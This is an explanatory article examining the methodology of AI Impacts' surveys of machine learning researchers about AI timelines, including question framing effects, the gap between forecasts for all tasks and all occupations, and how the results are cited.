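# How AI Impacts Has Answered Criticism of Its Surveys of Machine Learning Researchers

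## The surveys and their main questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a repeated survey of researchers who publish at the leading venues in artificial intelligence. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, when machines will outdo human workers at everything, and how good or bad the long-run result is likely to be. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey. The group describes its purpose as "answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence" (AI Impacts, 2024). Katja Grace, a researcher there, has led all four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. During the first wave Grace also worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and co-authors have come from Yale, Oxford and Bonn.

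The surveys have drawn wide attention for academic questionnaires. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 post in which Grace answers objections to the method, the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The group's own results page for the second wave, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists ten notable citations, including five in the New York Times and others in the Economist, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico. Specialists use the surveys too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of forecasting methods, includes the AI Impacts papers in its short list of major expert surveys and relies on the 2022 and 2023 waves for its figures on researchers' timelines.

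The surveys' size explains part of this. AI Impacts announced the 2023 wave as "probably the biggest ever survey of AI researchers", which it seems to have been, although a more recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger. Repetition probably matters more. Other groups have surveyed AI researchers once, each with its own definitions, whereas AI Impacts has asked similar people nearly the same questions since 2016, so journalists can report how the answers have changed as well as what they are. The results can also be reported as single numbers, such as the one Grace calls the headline result, a median probability of 5% that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.

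Critics have objected to the wording of the questions behind such numbers, the response rate, the analysis and the project's funding. Several of these objections depend on who received which question, a part of the design that is easy to misread.

### The waves so far

| Wave | Dates | Whom AI Impacts sampled | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | All 2015 authors at NIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
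| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 (first invitations on the 11th) | 2022 authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Not published | Not published | "Tens of thousands" | Not published | Not published |

NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR are the top machine learning conferences. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly, and JMLR is a journal.

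The 2016 row follows *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018). The 21% is based on 352 respondents, but a passage on demographics in the paper counts 406. The 2023 numbers come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team emailed 20,066 addresses, and 1,607 of those messages bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 15% answered at least one question. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses would lower the rate only slightly, to just under 14% (own calculation).

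The 2022 wave went to only half of the eligible authors because AI Impacts was sharing its email addresses with another survey team. It also included a "matched panel" of people who had taken part in the 2016 wave or in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They received a slightly longer questionnaire with the questions they had seen before, so that AI Impacts could compare the same individuals over time.

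Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025 under the same title and also covers the 2022 wave. The most obvious problem with comparing the two years is that the 2023 wave drew on four additional venues, and the journal version includes a check on this. Researchers who had published at the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 participants, and their opinions closely resembled those of the full sample. Forecasts from the old and new venues differed by about a quarter of a year on the main question about machines surpassing people at all tasks. They differed by about six years on the question about all occupations, which is small relative to forecasts that run into the next century.

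AI Impacts has changed its questions little between surveys. It has added some and made small edits where a description had become inaccurate, but it kept all the original AI tasks, including any that the team might have judged already achieved. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reworded many questions in their 2019 survey, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable.

### How a respondent passes through the survey

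Each researcher receives a personal email with a private link and a deliberately vague description of the subject. The 2023 email included an offer of $50. On the first screen of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts promised to keep responses anonymous, estimated a median completion time of around 15 minutes, and asked for "current best guesses" because many of the questions involve substantial uncertainty.

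After the introduction, the survey software randomly selects which question, or which version of a question, each person sees at each stage. One respondent in 2023 might have been asked to estimate when machines would surpass people at every task, then to judge an argument that AI research could become self-reinforcing and speed up sharply, then to estimate when AI would be able to do four narrower tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Another might have been asked when whole occupations would be automated, and been given four different tasks and a set of questions about misinformation and inequality. Both would have received the question about the long-run impact of advanced AI and one of three versions of a question about human extinction. Demographic questions come at the end.

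The number of answers varies widely between questions because most questions were shown to only some respondents. AI Impacts puts that share at between 5% and 50% for most questions. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 2,704 answered the question on long-run impact, 1,345 answered the set of eleven worrying scenarios, 299 answered the question on the argument about self-accelerating research, and around 250 answered about each of the 39 tasks. The nine in ten who did not answer the question on self-accelerating research had not been shown it.

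Questions are assigned at random so that the survey can cover many topics without asking anyone about all of them. The people who see a given question are therefore a random sample of everyone who took the survey, but the results are less precise than if everyone had answered. If about half of 299 people choose some answer, the 95% margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, compared with about two points if all 2,778 had answered (own calculation). Random assignment also doesn't correct for bias in which researchers choose to take the survey. If that group leans one way, each random sample of it will tend to lean the same way.

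Random assignment also lets AI Impacts measure the effect of wording. When two random groups get the same question in different words, a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. AI Impacts has included such comparisons in every wave, so much of the evidence critics use against the surveys comes from the surveys' own data.

### Every task and every occupation

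The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matched the best surgeon at twice the price would not meet this definition, and neither would a system that beat people at nearly everything but still needed a human supervisor. The instructions relax the definition by telling respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted onto a jury. Respondents should also "think feasibility, not adoption", which means forecasting when machines could do the work, whether or not any employer uses them. Finally, they should assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, such as from war.

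For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues deliberately tightened a definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which had asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They noted that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Dates from the two kinds of survey therefore should not be plotted as a single series.

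Other respondents are asked about "full automation of labor", or FAOL, instead. They first read that an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same instructions about juries and feasibility. They then forecast when this will happen for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Next, they name an existing occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable and forecast when it will. Finally, the survey asks about FAOL itself, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

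A narrower task counts as "feasible" once a lab with top-level resources could get AI to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab wants to. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, 32 were also in the 2022 survey. The seven new ones included fine-tuning an open-source language model and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

### Two ways of asking when

Every question about timing takes one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and write down how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. In the fixed-years framing, they get three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and write down the probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each. For HLMI the last period is 40 years, a mistake from an earlier wave that AI Impacts has kept so that the answers stay comparable.

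Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 25% within 10, 50% within 20, 75% within 40 and 90% within 60. The researcher would answer 5, 20 and 60 years if given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and 25%, 50% and 75% if given fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. These answers are points on the same curve, so the framing would not change a perfectly consistent person's forecast. Real respondents are not perfectly consistent, and the fixed-years framing has produced later dates in every published wave.

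The software again assigns half of the respondents to each framing at random, but this time it does so only once. Whoever starts with fixed years gets fixed years for every timing question, because switching between framings could confuse people. As a result, no respondent can notice that the two framings give different results and reconcile them.

### The headline forecasts

To get a single date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, pools the two framings, and averages all the curves. The forecast in the headlines is the year the average curve reaches 50%.

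For HLMI, that year was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For FAOL, it was 2136, 2164 and 2116. The HLMI date moved only one year earlier over the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months or so, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The same curves give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, 2029 and 2027 in the three waves, and of FAOL by 2036, 2050 and 2037.

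The 2023 date for HLMI is based on 1,714 people's answers and the 2016 date for FAOL on only 97, both counted before any cleaning of the data. Some dates also differ by a year or two between or within publications, which makes no substantive difference for forecasts this distant. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, but the later papers give 2060. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in the text and 2138 in an appendix table. This is probably due to rounding, since the original paper gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its body, and adding these to 2016 produces the two dates (own calculation).

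### The missing fourth wave

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has apparently not published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for more recent surveys of researchers, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Her October 2025 FAQ, written partly to clear up misunderstandings before those results appeared, described them as "coming soon", and that wording was unchanged in June 2026. The results had not been released by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a later survey.

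The FAQ's footnotes give a few details of the 2024 wave. Invitations went to tens of thousands of people, and those who did not want to take part could follow a link to explain why. AI Impacts has not published how many people took part or what they forecast, so its newest available figures date from October 2023. Anyone who says in late 2026 that "AI researchers expect" human-level machines by 2047 is citing opinions more than three years old, and the forecast moved by thirteen years between the last two published surveys.

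## Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2023 survey, the two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates seventeen years apart, a wider gap than the thirteen-year shift since the 2022 survey. AI Impacts found this effect while preparing its first survey and has reported it ever since. Critics and AI Impacts disagree about what the effect implies and about AI Impacts' practice of combining the two sets of answers into one date.

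### One question, turned round

Because chance decides who gets which framing, the half given fixed probabilities and the half given fixed years should produce much the same curve.

Asking for a year and asking for a probability don't produce the same answers. The difference is easiest to see in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates these for the 2023 wave, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has the matching numbers for the first wave.

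| Milestone and wave | Median years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Median chance within 10 years / 20 years / the last period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (40 years) |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% / 30% / 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL, 2016 | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% (50 years) |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% / 2% / 10% (50 years) |

Medians are the sensible summary here because a few respondents write "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. In 2023, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

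Take HLMI in 2023. Asked when the chance will reach 50%, the median respondent says 20 years. Asked about 20 years, the median respondent in the other half says 30%, and the median only gets to 50% at 40 years. The 10% point shows the same doubling, from 5 years to 10. ("The median respondent" is shorthand, since the three medians in a cell need not come from the same person.)

The gap remains after fitting curves to everyone's answers and averaging them. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the 875 people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for the 837 given fixed years. Those correspond to 2040 and 2057 (own calculation), compared with the published forecast of 2047. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because with groups this large the sampling error on the raw median of 20 years is around two years either way (own calculation).

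The FAOL answers also differ, but they are harder to compare. The fixed-probabilities half puts a 10% chance of full automation at 40 years and the fixed-years half puts it at 50, a fairly modest gap. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities half's 10% and 50% points gives a chance of about 23% at 50 years, against the fixed-years half's 10% (own calculation). The 50% dates can't be compared directly, because the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years and the fixed-probabilities half doesn't expect even odds until year 70. Any fixed-years date for a 50% chance of FAOL therefore depends heavily on how the fitted curve continues beyond the last answer.

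The effect also appears in forecasts for single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median forecast in the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample was even odds by 2043. Adamczewski points out that the same forecast was at the 85th percentile in the fixed-probabilities half, so about 85% of that group expected even odds sooner.

Grace and colleagues wrote after the first wave that they saw framing effects in all their prediction questions. AI Impacts was more cautious on its results page, reporting that the fixed-years framing gave later dates for "most of the tasks and occupations", and the medians there support this. For two of the 32 tasks, the fixed-years answers are as early as the fixed-probabilities answers or earlier at every point where they can be compared (own calculation). These tasks are translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document and transcribing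 accented speech in a noisy room. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents, or about a dozen per framing, so a couple of exceptions are not surprising.

### What might cause it

*Chance date bias*, a short undated AI Impacts page that names the effect, describes the evidence as "modest" and proposes no cause. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave the same pattern of answers when AI Impacts tried its questions on them, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI researchers. AI Impacts also writes that it has not seen the bias elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the first survey paper, in which Grace and colleagues cite two earlier psychological studies as having documented differences between the framings. Perhaps AI Impacts means only that it has not seen a difference in a consistent direction elsewhere.

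One obvious possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number is in view. Respondents who see "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may take those periods as a hint about the relevant timescale. This fits the forecasts for near-term tasks. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities half expected a 90% chance of superhuman play at the game Angry Birds within 6 years, while the fixed-years half gave 90% at 10 years, the first period offered. But anchoring should have the opposite effect for distant milestones. If people privately expect full automation in 70 or 90 years, a list that ends at 50 should pull their forecasts earlier, yet the fixed-years forecasts for FAOL are later. Anchoring on the years offered may contribute, but it can't explain the whole difference. Testing this properly would require offering different years to different people, and AI Impacts has offered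 everyone the same years for any given question.

The fixed-probabilities half might have a comparable problem with round numbers. For 13 of the 32 tasks in 2016, the three median answers were 5 years, 10 years, and then either 15 or 20 (own count). Those 13 include writing a top-40 pop song, beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. People in the fixed-years half gave more varied answers for the same tasks, with median chances at ten years ranging from 20% for the physical laws to 65% for transcribing speech. Each group had only a dozen or so people, so some of that spread is noise. Still, some people who are asked for years seem to default to 5, 10 and 20 without thinking very hard about the task.

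The fixed-probabilities question, which asks how many years will pass before HLMI is 90% likely, also suggests that it will become 90% likely at some point. Respondents who doubt this have to type "never" into a box meant for a number. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose 2016 chapter is now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same framing but supplied a "never" box to tick. Doubt is easy to express in the fixed-years framing because respondents can write 0%. In 2023, at least 15% of those given that framing did so when asked about full automation within 50 years. This explanation implies that fixed-years answers will be later for both near and distant milestones, which is roughly the observed pattern. The explanation is therefore more promising than anchoring, but AI Impacts reports no experiment that isolates this effect.

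Finally, there is some direct evidence that some people may misread the fixed-years question. The three probabilities are supposed to be cumulative, so they can't fall over time. Yet Grace and colleagues discarded 555 sets of answers from 206 people in 2023 because the probabilities fell. They don't say how many came from each framing. If nearly all came from the fixed-years half, where respondents write the probabilities themselves, about one in seven people in that half made the mistake at least once (own calculation).

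The most likely misreading is to treat the three boxes as separate periods. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% might mean a 20% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the twenty after that. This person expects even odds by year 20, but the analysis would record even odds at year 40. To catch such answers, AI Impacts removes sets that add up to 100%, but only when the same person also gave falling probabilities on another question. A respondent who misread every question but wrote rising numbers each time would pass the filter and push the fixed-years curve later. The number of such respondents is unknown.

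### Whether there is a belief to measure

If a change of wording that shouldn't matter can double the forecast time to HLMI, perhaps researchers have no date in mind, and the survey records whatever number the question prompts them to produce. Adamczewski raises a version of this objection in a footnote, saying that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" than to say that the experts disagree. Grace and colleagues accept much of the objection. In both the 2024 preprint and the journal version, they list the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts and write that even aggregate answers to a particular question may not be an accurate guide.

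Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a narrower complaint about the first wave in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a report on their own survey of AI experts. They said that it was unclear which framing was more accurate, and that no statistical analysis supported the claimed difference. The first point is right, and AI Impacts had already said so itself. The second is a little harsh, since Grace and colleagues had included the framing as a predictor in a regression on individual HLMI forecasts. The 2023 survey had over 800 people in each group and left no doubt that the effect exists.

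The strongest form of the objection, that researchers have no belief about timing at all, goes too far. Both halves put the tasks in a sensible order, agreeing in 2016 that AI would win at poker and StarCraft long before it could routinely produce publishable mathematics. Their forecasts also moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2023, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20, while the median chance of HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% to 50%. People making up numbers on the spot would be unlikely to produce these patterns. More likely, researchers hold a vague belief, something like "a few decades, and sooner than I used to think", and turn it into different numbers depending on the framing. If so, the surveys can support claims about the order of tasks and the direction in which forecasts have moved, but not a claim that researchers expect HLMI in 2047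 rather than 2040 or 2057.

Grace and colleagues found that the drop between 2022 and 2023 also appears within the fixed-probabilities half alone, where the typical date for a 50% chance came about 12.5 years closer, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. They also note that the 2023 fixed-years forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. This comparison understates the drop, because the 2022 fixed-years answers alone would have given a later date. They report no equivalent significance test for the fixed-years half, probably because those respondents never name a 50% date, which would have to be inferred from a fitted curve.

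### Keeping both and merging them

AI Impacts randomised people between the framings in 2016, before anyone outside had seen the results, so its policy was not a response to critics. It explained that it was asking about human-level AI in several ways "to reduce noise from unknown framing biases". Earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tended to use fixed years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they decided to "simply average" the two.

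They have done so ever since. In the preprint on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues write that they still do not know whether one framing is more accurate and have combined the two "with equal weight". In the corresponding passage of the journal version, they leave out that admission and state only that all displayed results combine both framings. This isn't quite true, since an appendix figure shows the HLMI curves for each framing separately, as a supplementary figure did for the first wave. But the abstract, the main charts and the forecasts for individual tasks all use combined data.

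Other teams have reported the two framings separately at least some of the time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, summarizes them in separate tables for respondents who were surveyed twice. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, lists answers to its fixed-date and fixed-probability questions in separate rows.

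The combined 2023 forecast for HLMI is 24 years, close to the midpoint of the 17 and 34 years that the two framings give separately. Those two answers can't both be right, and merging them corrects a bias only if the framings err in opposite directions and by similar amounts, which nobody has shown. If the main problem is that people misread the fixed-years boxes, the 17-year figure is the better measure of what respondents think, and merging makes the estimate worse. If the main problem is that the other question presupposes success and invites round numbers, 34 years is closer to their real view, and merging moves the forecast a decade too early. The case for merging is as a hedge, since the combined figure can't be as far off as the worse of the two. It can also still be used to track change between surveys, as long as half the sample gets each framing every time.

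The merged curve has drawbacks as a summary of opinion. Its narrow confidence band reflects the number of respondents and does not show how far the date would move under a different framing. The merged data also exaggerate how much researchers disagree, because some of the spread between individuals comes from which question each of them received. Adamczewski acknowledges this second problem but defends merging, arguing that a useful result requires some aggregation and that separate results should be available alongside it. That seems reasonable, but a reader who sees only the abstract learns that the HLMI date is 2047 and not that half the sample, taken alone, gave 2057.

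AI Impacts did not merge the two framings when it compared the first wave with older surveys. It used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the older surveys had asked that way. Comparing the merged figure of 2047 with the median of 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's respondents mixes different framings, as well as different definitions and dates.

### The 40-year mistake

The HLMI question uses a 40-year period where every other milestone uses 50, a difference AI Impacts attributes to a typo in the 2016 questionnaire. The paper on the 2016 survey gives the periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, which matches neither the HLMI question nor the other milestones.

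Keeping the error in later waves allowed a direct comparison between surveys. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% in 2016 to 50% in 2023, and neither figure depends on curve fitting. But the 40 years ended in 2056 for the 2016 survey and in 2063 for the 2023 survey, so some of the rise would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind.

Because of the error, the longest horizon the raw HLMI and FAOL answers share is 20 years, when the median chance of FAOL is still close to zero. Adamczewski gives this mismatch as a reason why the two sets of fixed-years answers can't be pooled without first fitting curves to them. The survey's most puzzling comparison, between all tasks and all occupations, therefore depends more on modelling choices than it needed to.

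AI Impacts could have corrected the question without giving up consistency. When it wanted to update a question about AI safety research in 2023, it gave half of the respondents the old wording and half the new, found no significant difference, and pooled the answers. It could similarly have offered 40 years to half of the HLMI group and 50 to the rest. That would have kept the link to 2016, started a corrected series, and provided a first, small test of whether the years offered influence the answers.

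## All tasks or all occupations

Respondents asked about all occupations (FAOL) forecast much later dates than those asked about all tasks (HLMI). The combined forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023 (own calculation). These gaps are much larger than the seventeen years between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

The surveys assign the questions at random, so the gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. Curve fitting widens the gap, but the raw answers already show one. In the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, the median number of years until a 50% chance was 50 more for FAOL than for HLMI in both 2016 and 2023 (own calculation). The gap also appears in more than one region. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found combined forecasts of 30 years for HLMI and 104 for FAOL among people who had been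 undergraduates in Asia, and of 74 and 169 years among those from North American universities.

### An order that should be impossible

Machines that have reached HLMI beat human workers at every task. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, those machines can also do every occupation, so FAOL can't come after HLMI. FAOL could come earlier, because people do many tasks that belong to no occupation.

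AI Impacts noticed the problem before any outside critic had the data. On its results page for the first wave, it noted that HLMI is "logically required to be after full automation of labor" and that respondents had nevertheless put it much earlier. The team had deliberately included the occupations version as another way of asking about human-level AI. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee, Grace meant the word "task" to be general enough to include any occupation. The definition of FAOL fits this, since it refers to machines that could carry out "the task" better and more cheaply, where the task is an occupation.

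The odd ordering also shows up for a single job. These are the median answers from 2016:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI (all tasks) | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 90 | 0.01% |
| An existing job among the last to go | 100 | 0% |

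Machine learning researchers expected machines to master every task ten years before they could do the job of an AI researcher. The median chance researchers gave to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within twenty years was a thousand times the median chance they gave to full automation of labor (FAOL).

### What differs between the questions

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention this difference in the 2024 preprint as a possible cause of the gap. It would make FAOL forecasts later than HLMI forecasts, as in the survey results, because someone who fears a war or a collapse has to allow for it only when forecasting FAOL.

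The fear would have to be extreme, though. The median views from 2023 were a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years if science is undisturbed and a 2% chance of FAOL within 20 years with no such assumption. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, a respondent can consistently hold both views only by giving at most a 7% chance to two decades without major disruption (own calculation). The former employee also argues that nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and a pandemic much worse than COVID are not likely enough over such short periods to explain the gap between the two forecasts. The post also suggests that most respondents probably don't read closely enough for a missing sentence to matter. AI Impacts could test this by adding the sentence to half of the FAOL questionnaires, but it has not reported doing so.

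Before they reach the FAOL question, people in the FAOL group also forecast when four named jobs will be automated, and when one job they pick as among the last will be. It isn't clear whether the four named jobs should make their FAOL dates earlier or later. Truck driving and retail looked close to automation in 2016, so a respondent who anchored on them would give an earlier date. Surgeons and AI researchers are examples of jobs that are hard to automate, so thinking about them could lead to a later one.

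The request for a last job seems more powerful. It sends respondents looking for the hardest occupation they can think of, just before they have to answer for all occupations. In 2016, the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years for the last job and 50, 90 and 200 for FAOL. People seem to have carried the one answer over to the other. (The 90 is slightly impossible in its own right, since machines can't do every job before they can do one of them.)

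The HLMI group gets no similar nudge. A forecast for "every task" should depend on the hardest task, just as one for "every occupation" should depend on the hardest occupation, but a person reading quickly may picture typical tasks instead. A result from 2023 supports this. The combined forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years longer than the forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI would have to be able to solve such problems. Few of the people who forecast HLMI were also asked the mathematics question, so they need not have contradicted themselves, but they don't seem to have had tasks that hard in mind.

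If this is right, the FAOL group has thought more carefully about what the definition requires. That doesn't make its date more accurate, because dwelling on the hardest case can also lead people to overestimate how long it will take. Thinking about the last job also can't explain the whole gap, because respondents forecast the automation of AI researchers before they reach that request, and in 2016 the median for AI researchers was already later than the median for HLMI.

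AI Impacts could easily run a clean test by asking about FAOL with no lead-in, or by asking the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first. It has reported neither experiment. The former employee instead suggests using existing data to test whether HLMI respondents generalise from the four narrow tasks they have just seen, by comparing the HLMI forecasts of people who happened to get easy tasks with those of people who got hard ones. But in the first wave, Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI near the start and about narrow tasks well after it, so the narrow tasks can't have caused the 75-year gap in that wave.

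The preprint gives two more possible explanations, both drawn from conversations in which AI Impacts tested its questions on people. Respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they might answer the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Either would make the FAOL forecasts later, but neither fits the rest of the data very well.

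The former employee points out that the explanation requires researchers to expect more than fifty years of AI-assisted robotics before machines match the human hand. Respondents who forecast physical tasks directly were much more optimistic, giving even odds that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. The jobs that people named as the last to be automated are also evidence against the explanation. Grace and colleagues sorted these into standard occupational categories, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science had 77, healthcare 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media 39. Some jobs in these categories involve manual work, but none of the categories would include plumbers or electricians.

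It is harder to rule out that respondents were predicting when automation would be adopted rather than when it would become possible. A lag of decades between the two is long but conceivable. The phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest a change in the economy, but it can't be responsible for the late dates, because respondents had already given very late dates for the last job before they saw it. A more general tendency to think about employment whenever a question mentions jobs might be responsible.

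### One event or two

All of these explanations depend on HLMI and FAOL being the same event, or nearly so, with something distorting the answers. Respondents may instead have taken them to be different events and answered each question sensibly. In ordinary speech, a task has a clear finish, while an occupation also includes noticing what needs doing, dealing with vague expectations and being responsible when things go wrong. A machine that could do any task someone handed it might still be unable to run a hospital department. The former employee's best guess is along these lines, and the 49 people who named management jobs as among the last to be automated would presumably agree.

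This reading came up in a dispute about another survey. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised a question that offered experts only three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. To show how much wording can matter, Yarrow cited AI Impacts' 69-year gap, attributing it to essentially just changing "tasks" to "occupations". One of the institute's authors agreed that framing matters but replied that equating tasks with occupations is "reasonably disputed". Yarrow granted that the distinction makes sense on reflection, but said it isn't obvious beforehand and that AI Impacts had itself been surprised.

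Yarrow's summary leaves out the lead-in questions and the assumption about science, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of one word. But Yarrow is right that a survey with only the HLMI question would have given no hint of a problem. AI Impacts deserves credit for running the comparison and publishing the awkward result.

The two-events reading makes the respondents' answers consistent, but it conflicts with how people describe the earlier date. If respondents were thinking of bounded, well-specified tasks, their forecast for 2047 was weaker than the one reported in the abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version, that machines would outperform humans "in every possible task". The FAOL date would then be the relevant one for when AI could replace AI researchers, or anyone else with a complicated job.

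A third estimate is only weak evidence for the earlier HLMI date. AI Impacts also asks people how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues extrapolate from the 2023 answers and get a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this is the median across separate research areas, and "every task" would require even the slowest area to reach human level. It also leaves out abilities that no current research area covers.

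Changes in the forecasts over time are also inconclusive. The former employee treats the volatility of the FAOL forecasts as a sign that the survey measures them badly. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the forecast wait shrank by about 35% for both milestones, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL (own calculation), as if two groups were reacting to the same news. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI fell by about 18% while the wait for FAOL rose by about as much, but the 2016 figure for FAOL comes from fewer than a hundred people.

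A commenter on the former employee's post distrusts the FAOL answers for a different reason. Automating everything would include automating managers and politicians, which the commenter considers an AI takeover, and some respondents may pick a remote date to avoid admitting the possibility. This explanation is hard to test. "Every task" also includes managing and governing, so the explanation works only if the word "occupation" makes the implication of a takeover more vivid.

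Respondents' explanations might help account for the gap. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes two optional boxes after the FAOL question, one for comments on how respondents had interpreted it and one for the considerations that had mattered to them. Each box was shown only to a random subset of respondents. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire has the same two boxes. Grace and colleagues do not use these comments when they discuss the gap.

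### Which date people quote

Adamczewski argues that reporting separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, which seem to answer the same question, mostly helps readers pick the date that suits what they already believe. Adamczewski checked which date gets quoted in the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and none gave a date only for FAOL. The other thirteen gave neither date, and most of them cited the survey without any numbers.

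The sample is only seven citations, and Google Scholar's ranking did not select them at random. Even if it had, the true share that mention only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99% (own calculation). The former employee also says that most people report only the HLMI results, but this adds little evidence because the five papers the post lists as examples are all among Adamczewski's six. As a counterexample, the post cites a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk by the blogger Scott Alexander, which notes the difference. Still, nobody has produced an example of someone reporting only the occupations result, and there is little doubt that reporting only HLMI is more common.

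It is less clear whether it reflects preconceptions. Several of the six papers are about existential risk or transformative AI, and an early date suits those subjects. But a paper could have innocent reasons to quote the HLMI forecast. It comes first in the abstract, more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question in 2023 (1,714 against 774), and HLMI sounds more like the "artificial general intelligence" that most readers want to know about. Other parts of the survey, including the question on long-run impact, also ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Even news coverage that includes both forecasts can emphasize HLMI, as in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which has only the HLMI forecast in its headline.

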